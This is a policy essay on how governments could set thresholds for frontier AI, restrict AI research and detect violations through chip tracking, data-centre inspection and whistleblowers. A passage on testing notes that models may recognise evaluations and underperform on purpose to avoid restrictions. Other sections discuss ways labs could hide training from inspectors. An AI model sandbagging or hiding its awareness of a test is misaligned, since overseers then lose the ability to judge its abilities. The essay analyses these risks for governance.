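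OpenAI now proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which is sensible given these gaps. Whether it becomes a common standard depends on other labs publishing their scores. thezvi notes that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations but has not named one. thezvi also suspects that securities law may keep Anthropic from releasing comparable figures before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

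### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold is based directly on what a model can do, so it needs no substitute measure. Testers give the model tasks such as finding a flaw in secure software or planning a biology experiment, and the duty or prohibition applies if the model succeeds. This catches a dangerous model however the lab made it, including by fine-tuning, reasoning or distillation. A government body can run the tests if the lab gives it access to the model.

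But tests quickly become too easy. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, ranked fifth among the models that Epoch AI then tracked. It scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and 12% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The best scores are now 96% and 100%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*. Once a model gets everything right, a regulator can't use the test to tell whether its successor is slightly or vastly better. A legal threshold tied to a named benchmark would soon need a harder test, and somebody would have to decide which score on the new test matched the old threshold.

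The method that Ho and colleagues developed could let a regulator retire an old test and keep the same scale, because it estimates the difficulty of each benchmark along with the ability of each model. In simulated data with realistic noise, their index detected a sudden doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. That is accurate enough to justify questions from an inspector, but a law that automatically stopped every lab when the alarm went off would often stop them for no reason.

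Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Ho and colleagues note that scores often change with the wording of the instructions, the software tools around the model and the amount of compute it may use to think. A failed test shows only that the model didn't succeed under those conditions. If a user later finds a better way to prompt it, the model may cross the threshold without further training.

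Test results are even harder to interpret when a model can recognise that it is being tested. It might behave well because it recognises the test, or do badly on purpose if its training has taught it that high scores lead to restrictions. OpenAI expects this awareness to increase as perplexity falls, and expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable. Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary use, or examine a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test. Pachocki's call for a successor to chain-of-thought monitors suggests that he doesn't expect written reasoning to be enough for much longer.

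This affects behavioural tests more than capability tests. If a model writes working code to break into a protected system, the testers know it can, whatever it believed about the situation. If it doesn't, they learn much less, because the model either lacked the ability or didn't use it. A regulator can therefore rely on capability tests to show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

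A lab can test a model only once it is at least partly trained, and by then it is a working model that someone could steal or misuse. Accurate forecasts of a model's abilities before training would help. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple formula could describe how scores on several popular benchmarks improve with training compute, as long as the ratio of data to model size stays the same. A regulator could require a lab to submit such a forecast before a large run. The forecast would be most reliable for a bigger version of a familiar model and least reliable after a change of method, when the regulator would need it most. Scores on popular benchmarks are also much easier to forecast than an ability that no earlier model has had.

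### Choosing a line for a ban and for a gate

A ban on dangerous development needs a limit that works before anyone has built the dangerous model, and training compute is the only one of the three that reliably does. A lab can't claim it exceeded a compute limit by surprise, and inspectors can check compute from physical records. But the limit has to be low, with a large margin for fine-tuning, reasoning and several years of better methods, so it will also forbid some harmless models. Adding a perplexity limit would make the ban more robust, because a lab with an unexpectedly good method would have to stop partway through a run even if it was within the compute limit.

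A gate can use capability tests because it governs what may be done with a model that already exists. It still needs a simpler way to determine which models to test, and compute is suitable for that too. A mistake in this trigger does less harm than a mistake in the trigger for a ban. If the compute threshold is too low, some ordinary models go through unnecessary tests. If it is too high, the regulator can add other triggers, such as a perplexity score or a large amount of later training. However, this kind of gate cannot prevent the creation of a model that is already dangerous during testing.

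Regulators could try to offset erosion by lowering a compute limit each year, dividing it by g, the annual improvement factor, to hold capability constant. After four years, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 1.2 × 10²² if g is three, and to about 8 × 10²⁰ if g is six. With chips that do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would reach the original limit in 12 days, eight chips would reach the first lowered limit in 18 days, and one chip would reach the second in nine days. Inspectors can find a building with 1,000 chips much more easily than one chip in an office.

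The regulator would also have to know g. If it assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate was sixfold, then after four years the limit would permit 2⁴, or 16, times as much effective compute as intended. The opposite mistake would make the limit 16 times too strict and could shut down medical or scientific models that posed no danger. The regulator could reduce this error by measuring g, for instance by comparing how low a perplexity the best approved runs reached each year with the same compute, though this would miss gains from reasoning and later training. Tadepalli considers better efficiency data the most valuable data to collect for judging the risk of runaway progress, and a licensing system would produce some of it.

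Lowering the limit would also be politically difficult. Each reduction would outlaw training runs that were legal the year before, while cheaper chips brought more companies up to the limit. Those companies would press for a higher limit when safety required a lower one. An automatic schedule of reductions that the regulator could correct once a year would withstand this pressure better than a new vote on each reduction.

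A falling threshold can therefore work for a few years if methods improve about threefold a year, and for a much shorter time if they improve 16-fold or more. To keep a ban in force for decades, governments would also have to slow that improvement by restricting some of the research.

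## Whether governments can restrict research as well as training runs

Scher and colleagues at MIRI call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They include it in their draft agreement anyway, because they see no other way to stop a cap on training compute from eroding.

Scher and colleagues worry more about a sudden advance in AI methods than about steady erosion of the limits, which regulators could see coming. Someone might find a much better way to use fine-tuning or inference and make permitted models dangerous with little warning. Researchers might also succeed with an approach other than deep learning that needs far less hardware, such as a closer imitation of the brain. There is some reason to think such gains are possible, since a teenager has heard perhaps 100 million words while a large language model trains on trillions. If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, governments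 might have to monitor ordinary home computers as well as data centres. Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it were feasible.

### What MIRI's draft would forbid

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capability toward superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
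- methods for spreading training over many sites, so that a developer could work outside monitored data centres, and methods designed to get around the compute thresholds;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the agreement's technical body would classify all such research as either controlled or banned. Controlled work could continue, but governments would monitor it and let the division review it. Banned work would have to stop, and no country could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. The list is long because a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and Scher and colleagues want each of those governments to be responsible for its own part.

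Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalizes violations, and runs a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident. Inspectors would check that training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist.

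The whitelist is the most practical part of this scheme because an inspector can check the code for a training run against it. The definition of banned research is much weaker. It uses "significantly" and "dramatically" without giving numbers, and the division could move the line between controlled and banned work whenever it thought conditions had changed. That flexibility suits a fast-moving field, but researchers who risk prison need to know beforehand what the law forbids, and American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know this. A national version would need a published list of banned topics, with examples.

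### Three cases near the boundary

Suppose a hospital group is building a model to read scans and finds a method that halves the compute needed to train it. The model is an exempt application, but a good training method often works on other models too. In 2015, researchers at the University of Freiburg designed a network called U-Net to outline cells in microscope images, and it later became the core of image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

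If officials judged the hospital's method by its purpose, it would be legal, but a lab could then evade the ban by doing its research on medical data. If they judged it by its likely effects, as the draft's wording suggests, they would have to review much of ordinary machine learning. The least harmful answer may be to let the hospital use the method without publishing it, but the draft doesn't allow this, because it forbids publishing only research that it also forbids doing. If the model took more than 10²² FLOP to train, inspectors would also have to reject the new method until someone added it to the whitelist.

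Safety research can also raise capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this technique. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The technique then helped turn language models into ChatGPT. A regulator applying Article VIII would have had good reason to ban this research because it raised capability, even though the technique's safety benefits were an equally good reason to want every lab to use it.

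Article VIII exempts specific applications but not safety research. This is awkward for MIRI because its proposed halt would end only after alignment researchers had built up years of success. But labs could easily abuse a general exemption by describing capability research as safety work. Controlled status would let safety research continue under supervision, though officials would have to decide for each project whether the improvement in safety was worth the added capability.

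A faster chip is easier to classify, because engineers can measure its speed and power use. It makes a forbidden training run easier to hide, though it doesn't make a permitted run more capable, since the cap counts operations. The draft would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Two chips that were each ten times as fast would take about 19 months and could fit in a single computer.

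Research on chip manufacturing is difficult to restrict. Inspectors can recognize a finished AI chip by features such as its large amount of high-bandwidth memory. But factories use some of the same processes for AI chips and smartphone chips, so a better process developed for phones could also improve AI chips. A strict ban on manufacturing advances would therefore hold back industries that have little to do with AI.

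### How earlier restrictions fared

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government required it. Around 1940, Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

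Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by law from the moment anyone produces it, until officials release it. This "born secret" rule covers universities and private companies as well as government laboratories. Congress loosened the act in 1954 so that companies could develop civilian nuclear power, but the rule has lasted 80 years.

The rule's main court test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the information was secret even if some of it was Morland's own original work, according to the New York Law Journal. On 26 March, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*., he saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details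 and feared that ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". About six months later, a newspaper printed the information and the government dropped the case. No higher court ever decided whether the rule was constitutional.

The rule therefore survived but failed to keep that secret. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have them. It is hard to know how much secrecy has contributed to this slow spread, because a bomb also requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

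The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also restricts private inventors. If a patent application might harm national security, the government can forbid the inventor to publish or use the invention. Scher and colleagues note that officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone. The act is still in force after 75 years, perhaps because it affects few people and lets them claim compensation. It would have little effect on AI methods because a lab can avoid it by not applying for a patent.

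Controls on cryptography affected far more companies, and they didn't last. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Americans could use it at home but needed a licence to export it, so Netscape made a version of its web browser with weaker encryption for foreign customers. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued because the controls also restricted him from putting his encryption program online or presenting it at conferences. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, backed his lawsuit.

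A district court ruled for Bernstein and held that his source code was speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion, so the case set no binding precedent. By then the government had moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in 2000 it lifted most of the remaining controls on published source code. The lawsuit and commercial interests both added to the pressure to loosen the controls. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, online shops needed it, and American firms were losing sales.

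The export controls on encryption at least had a clear boundary. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that they set public thresholds for key length, in bits, so companies could work out their obligations. Nobody has a comparable number for how much an idea advances AI.

The US government used export controls against an AI lab in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic employs many foreigners and had no practical way to exclude only them, so it switched the models off. De Mooy writes that the shutdown lasted 19 days.

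That order concerned finished models, but export law can restrict research too. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so the government could force a lab to take its foreign researchers off a project. It couldn't use the same rule to stop a team of only Americans. Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, export rules also generally exempt published research.

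Biologists restricted some of their own research in the 1970s. In 1974 leading researchers called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The next year, at the Asilomar conference in California, they agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the research it funded. Private companies were not bound by these rules, but many followed them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for every laboratory in the city. The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as experiments went ahead without the feared accidents.

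In 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. It could only ask privately funded researchers to pause too. In 2017 officials replaced the pause with a review of each risky project before funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. He also asked for a plan to restrict such research when it had no federal funding, including new legislation if the government lacked the power.

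### Free speech in the United States

American courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, an order not to publish something. Mark and Scher conclude that a law classifying AI research would lead to such an order. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

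The government would find that test very hard to meet for a paper on training methods. Morland's article described a weapon that everyone knew could destroy a city, whereas a paper on a better way of adjusting a model's weights would be one small step toward a danger that experts still argue about. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gives government lawyers more evidence to cite, but they would still have to connect a particular paper to irreparable harm.

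Scher also worked on MIRI's draft, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles to it. But neither he nor Mark treats the law as settled. On its page for a later version of their paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, MIRI calls the analysis a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

The First Amendment protects computer code less than it protects a paper because code also makes a machine do something. Federal appeals courts have held that code can qualify as speech, as Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* explains, but whether running a program qualifies is a separate question. In 2001 one of those courts upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did rather than the ideas in it.

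Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which people cannot read. One of three Lawfare articles makes the same argument about weights. Another calls the free-speech objection to a proposed California safety law "quite weak", although its writers disagree about whether the law was a good idea. The third, however, warns that courts may strike down AI rules unless lawmakers specify precisely what they are regulating.

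The government has more freedom to regulate what researchers do than what they publish. Testing a new training method on a thousand chips is an experiment, and the law already restricts experiments with dangerous viruses even when the scientists intend to publish the results. Congress could require approval for any test of a new training method that uses more than a certain amount of compute, with much less legal risk than banning papers. Even if a court treated this requirement as a restriction on speech, it might accept a licensing system with proper safeguards. The safeguards Mark and Scher list are clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to go to court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal.

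A rule on experiments also suits the way labs work better than a ban on publishing, because labs already keep many of their best methods secret and could go on using them under such a ban. But even with a rule on experiments, engineers could still explain ideas to each other or take them to a new employer.

A ban on teaching would raise the free-speech problem again. The Supreme Court did uphold one in 2010, which barred an American group from training designated terrorist organizations in peaceful conflict resolution. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent, which could help it defend rules aimed at future AI risks. However, that ban covered help given directly to foreign terrorist groups, which is very different from a university lecture on AI training methods.

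Any research ban would also need a new law. Mark and Scher find that no federal agency currently has the authority to classify AI research.

### Labs that pay for themselves

The government avoids much of this trouble when it pays for the research, because it can often decline to fund an experiment that it could not easily forbid. The NIH enforced its rules on recombinant DNA this way. But frontier labs get most of their money from investors and customers, so conditions on research grants would mainly affect universities.

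Government contracts give officials some influence over a lab but little control over its research. In 2026 the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A court temporarily blocked the resulting sanctions. EFF, which filed a brief in the case, considers them illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. A safety condition applied equally to every supplier would be easier to defend, but a lab could still turn down the contract and continue its research.

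The government could also offer labs incentives to limit risky research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that if automated AI research becomes dangerous enough, incentives should encourage labs to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks.

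Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for paying researchers. From 1994, an international centre gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. But those scientists were facing unemployment, while AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world. A government would have to offer a great deal to persuade most of them to give up frontier work.

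### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research and generally does not cover research and development before a product reaches the market. To restrict this research, the EU would have to amend the Act or pass a separate law. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights says scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but it also allows laws to limit that freedom when this is necessary and proportionate. A European research ban would therefore face a broad proportionality test instead of the strong American presumption against prior restraints.

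Chinese companies have less legal protection against a ban. China's constitution mentions freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a national law for violating the constitution. The government has also been willing to punish forbidden research. In 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison, and China later made it a specific crime to implant edited human embryos.

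China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research that developers do not offer to the public as a service. *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, a 2026 opinion column in Business Standard, reports that officials met technology companies to discuss limits on exporting the best Chinese models, and that legal scholars had worked on a law that could keep some models from the public. Both measures would control who gets a finished model without stopping a lab from building a stronger one for use inside China.

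### What AI research shares with the successful cases

The nuclear rules are the best precedent for a long restriction on private research, and AI resembles nuclear work in some useful ways. Frontier AI experiments need scarce, expensive equipment, whereas encryption programs could run on any home computer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. These companies also have experience keeping their methods secret because the methods are commercially valuable.

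In June the director of the CIA called the abilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. But he was defending controls on who may use finished models, and use is much easier to regulate than what researchers investigate.

AI research differs from nuclear research more than it resembles it. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear research was mostly a government project, and hardly any company had products that depended on it. AI methods are used in products across the economy, much of the basic knowledge is public, and a new idea can be useful without any rare material. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the barriers to AI development are significantly lower than those to building a nuclear weapon. Congress also acted a year after Hiroshima had made clear what nuclear technology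 could do.

In these respects AI research is closer to cryptography, where commercial demand and foreign competition weakened the controls within a few years of the internet becoming commercial. An agreement that included China would reduce the foreign competition but not the commercial demand. Recombinant DNA research also lends some support to Bostrom's worry that people will think a pause was pointless if nothing bad happens, because biologists accepted limits while they were worried and relaxed them when nothing went wrong.

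Governments can restrict private research, and in a few fields have done so for decades. The rules that lasted covered a narrow subject or affected few people. For AI, this record favours rules on chip design, approval for large experiments, and a list of permitted methods for medium-sized training runs. A general ban on ideas that advance AI would be much harder to define, and in the United States it would probably fail in court wherever it covered papers and teaching. The narrower rules would leave researchers free to publish and run small experiments, so methods would keep improving, though perhaps more slowly.

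## Whether violations could be detected

Large training runs need thousands of chips, which someone has to make, sell, install and power, and each step leaves evidence. A better training method may exist only in the heads and notebooks of the people who thought of it, so inspectors would have much more trouble detecting restricted research than large training runs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how countries could check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a lab's reports of its work are true and that the work is legal. They would also have to rule out unreported work in both known and hidden data centres. A cheat will try to evade whichever check is weakest. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of illegal runs in known data centres but only 30% in hidden ones. Anyone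 able to hide a data centre would then face a 30% risk of being caught, so the penalty would have to be more than three times the gain to deter them.

Baker and colleagues mostly have rival governments in mind. A regulator checking a private lab in its own country has an easier job, because the lab has no army or intelligence service to help it hide a data centre, and its staff, suppliers and power company are within reach of the police.

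### Counting chips from the factory onward

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, probably using only two or three plants for most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips also need.

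Inspectors could start counting chips at a handful of factories. Under MIRI's draft agreement, they would follow each chip through testing, packaging and sale until it reached a monitored data centre. Governments would update a register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved one. Owners could destroy broken chips only under supervision, since someone might otherwise report a working chip as scrap.

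Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check n at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of registered chips are missing, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.1% are missing, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks. The checks rely on ordinary tools such as serial numbers, shipping records and cameras, and Baker and colleagues consider them less technically demanding than their other hardware methods. But sampling cannot find a chip that was never on the register, so the method depends on a complete count at the factory.

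Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but they give no source, and the tenfold range suggests the number is very uncertain. For comparison, Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in total in 2024. Even 100,000 H100s would be enough for a large secret project if one organization controlled them, although smuggled chips may be scattered among many buyers.

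China also has a growing chip industry, which inspectors at TSMC would not see. If China made a million H100-equivalents a year and hid 1% of them, it would be hiding 10,000 a year. An agreement that included China could put inspectors in its factories. Without one, the United States and its allies would have to rely on intelligence gathering.

### Why MIRI draws the line at 16 chips

MIRI's draft would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The number follows from the draft's two compute thresholds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If the chips spend half their time on useful work, 16 of them perform

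16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At that rate, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes compulsory, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Scher and colleagues estimate one week and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 can do twice as fast. On either assumption, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could easily cross the lower threshold in secret but would need years to cross the upper one.

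Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight chips. Scher (2025) had used that figure in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* A lower limit would slow secret training but give inspectors many more small clusters to find.

The table uses Scher and colleagues' faster rate and their judgments about how easy each size of cluster is to find. The power figures cover only the chips, at 700 watts each.

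| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Very difficult |

The largest data centres need substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph, and infrared cameras can detect their heat. A violator might hide a data centre at an industrial site that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter. Burying the power lines to hide them would take a long time, and satellites could see the construction.

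Clusters of a few hundred to a few thousand chips are the most worrying because they are small enough to hide but could still break MIRI's ban within weeks or months. MIRI wants a low limit for safety, but a higher one would be easier to police because small clusters would take longer to reach it. 1,000 chips would take about four months to reach the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100 chips would take more than three years.

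MIRI's draft calls for monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The remaining clusters above the 16-chip limit would take up to two years. Most of the world's AI chips are in a small number of big data centres, so starting with the largest clusters would cover most chips quickly, but it would also give owners of small clusters plenty of time to hide them.

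### What inspectors could see inside a data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. People and cameras on site can already confirm that nobody has removed or replaced hardware, and a power meter can show whether it is switched off. MIRI's draft relies on these checks for its fallback rule, which requires owners to turn off any cluster whose use inspectors cannot verify. That rule would disrupt AI services that people already use, because they run on the same chips.

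Power readings can also show roughly how hard the chips are working. If a lab reports that its chips spent a month answering customers' questions, inspectors could check whether that work accounts for the electricity used. Baker and colleagues warn that such estimates are imprecise and suit rules where a small amount of unreported computing wouldn't matter much.

This imprecision is a serious problem for MIRI's ceiling. At the rate in the table, 100,000 chips could complete more than 3,000 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so a single illegal run would be 0.03% of the site's yearly work. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 16% of the year's work and be very hard to pass off as measurement error. Power accounting is therefore much better for enforcing a limit near today's frontier than one far below it.

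A second method is to record samples of the data passing between servers, using devices that Baker and colleagues call network taps, and compare them with what the lab says it was doing. Taps between servers would miss much of the traffic among chips, and catching all of it would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. The lab would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key.

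Inspectors could instead ask the lab for its training code, data and intermediate versions of the model, then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training run on computers they trust. If a lab had falsified 5% of the parts, repeating 50 of them would have a 92% chance of exposing it, by the same formula as for missing chips. But a lab might be able to construct a convincing record of a run that never happened. Researchers have proposed tests for forged records, but nobody has a complete solution. The lab would also want proof that the inspectors' computers could not leak its model to a competitor.

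The most direct method would be for AI chips to record their own work. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, which could sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets inspectors test a model without being able to copy it. Nvidia and other chip designers have built or announced versions of this feature, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic.

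These chip features are probably not secure enough to rely on against a determined government. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Owners have physical control of their chips and plenty of time to look for a flaw. A flaw in the hardware usually can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

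Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips able to resist secret tampering by a competent state. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and thought the work would still take two to five years.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) similarly judges that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. The estimate is encouraging because it rests on pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and intensive use of AI by secretive militaries. The paper proposes installing special monitoring hardware in data centres and running the tests in a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust.

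The agreement among these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Scher co-wrote Harack and colleagues' report and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker and colleagues'. Baker and colleagues released theirs as a working paper before formal peer review, and they say that many of the technologies remain unbuilt or untested. Harack (2026), writing in *AI Verification* in April, still described what new tools "could" do.

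A compute limit would also restrict less after five years. If methods improve threefold each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will by then achieve as much as a run 243 times larger would today. Inspectors might become able to verify the limit only once it no longer restricted anything important. A government that wanted a limit sooner would have to depend on people inside data centres and on switching off chips whose use they could not check.

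### Telling training from inference

Because MIRI's draft forbids large training runs but not inference, inspectors have to tell the two apart. One promising difference is how much data the chips exchange. During training, groups of chips process different data and then combine the results. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange involves about 200 gigabytes. A connection of 25 gigabits a second, the speed the draft uses to define a cluster, would take 64 seconds to carry it. In a run with 50,000 exchanges, the transfers alone would take 37 days.

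Running a model needs far less traffic between groups of chips. Even a data centre producing a million tokens a second would need only about a thousandth of that connection's capacity to send out the text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links within small groups and install slow ones between them. Scher describes this as early-stage work, with basic details such as the size of the groups still open.

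The method would fail if researchers learned to train well over slow connections. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will become practical with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. If no efficiency were lost, 63 separate sets of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. MIRI's draft bans this arrangement, but satellites and power records would be almost useless for finding it. Sales records and informants would be more likely to reveal it, because somebody has to buy and connect about a thousand chips.

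Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference, because generating a model's many attempts at a task is itself inference. Patterns in power use can help separate training from ordinary use, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to identify a particular kind of training. Examining the code and data for every large job would be the safest approach for a regulator, but also the most intrusive for the lab.

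### Keeping track of researchers

Scher calls checking for banned research "one of our big question marks". MIRI's main reason for optimism is that few people work at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate the number at 5,000. They counted 2,708 contributors named in reports on six leading models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, then raised the figure to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. They think only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

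Interviewing the 5,000 researchers at leading companies is manageable. If each researcher had two interviews a year and each inspector conducted 450, the work would take about 22 inspectors. Including the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would raise that number to more than 300. Someone outside both groups might still develop an unusual approach that needs little hardware.

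Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would interview current and former researchers about their work. The researcher's own government could have someone in the room to prevent misconduct, such as improper questions, but that person's presence could also frighten a researcher who knew about a secret government project. In those cases, inspectors would learn more from contradictions between several people's accounts than from any single answer.

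Employment records are harder for one person to falsify. If a dozen specialists in training methods left their jobs in the same month and stopped publishing, inspectors would have good reason to ask where they had gone. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb. A halt in publication is weaker evidence in AI because companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

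Whistleblowers could reveal what records and interviews don't show. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few methods ready to use now. They suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between inspectors and staff, so that an employer can't easily cut off contact. MIRI's draft adds asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

Frontier projects have involved many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. The chances are not independent, because everyone on a project may share the same loyalties or fear the same punishment. In the United States, 1,200 lab employees signed the July letter on pacing AI, which suggests that many staff take the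 danger seriously, but a secret government project could select people who don't.

### Inspectors who work inside the lab

An embedded evaluator can watch research as it happens. American nuclear plants have had embedded inspectors for decades. Scher describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant to walk around, talk to staff and check the daily logs. Federal rules give them the same access as regular employees and forbid the plant from announcing their arrival.

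METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which revealed the speedup there, partly tested the same idea. But Anthropic had invited the evaluators and could redact their report, whereas a nuclear plant cannot send a resident inspector away or edit what the inspector tells the regulator. The visit shows that evaluators can do useful work inside a lab that cooperates, but it is much weaker evidence that they could catch a lab trying to deceive them.

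Two inspectors would also have far more to follow at a lab than at a power plant. A reactor's design changes slowly, and its operators already know which readings indicate danger. If a lab's researchers started 10,000 experiments a week, and each inspector could review six an hour for 40 hours, the two would review fewer than 5% of them. They could use the lab's records of chip use to find the largest experiments and concentrate on those, but they could easily miss an important idea tested on a small model.

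MIRI proposes embedding auditors from the United States and China in selected organizations, such as former AI labs that say they now work only on products. A national regulator could begin with its own inspectors, who would raise fewer worries about espionage. There are few frontier labs, so even 20 inspectors at each would cost far less than the labs spend on chips. Finding people who understand the research and have no financial interest in it would probably be harder than paying them.

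### When AI does the research

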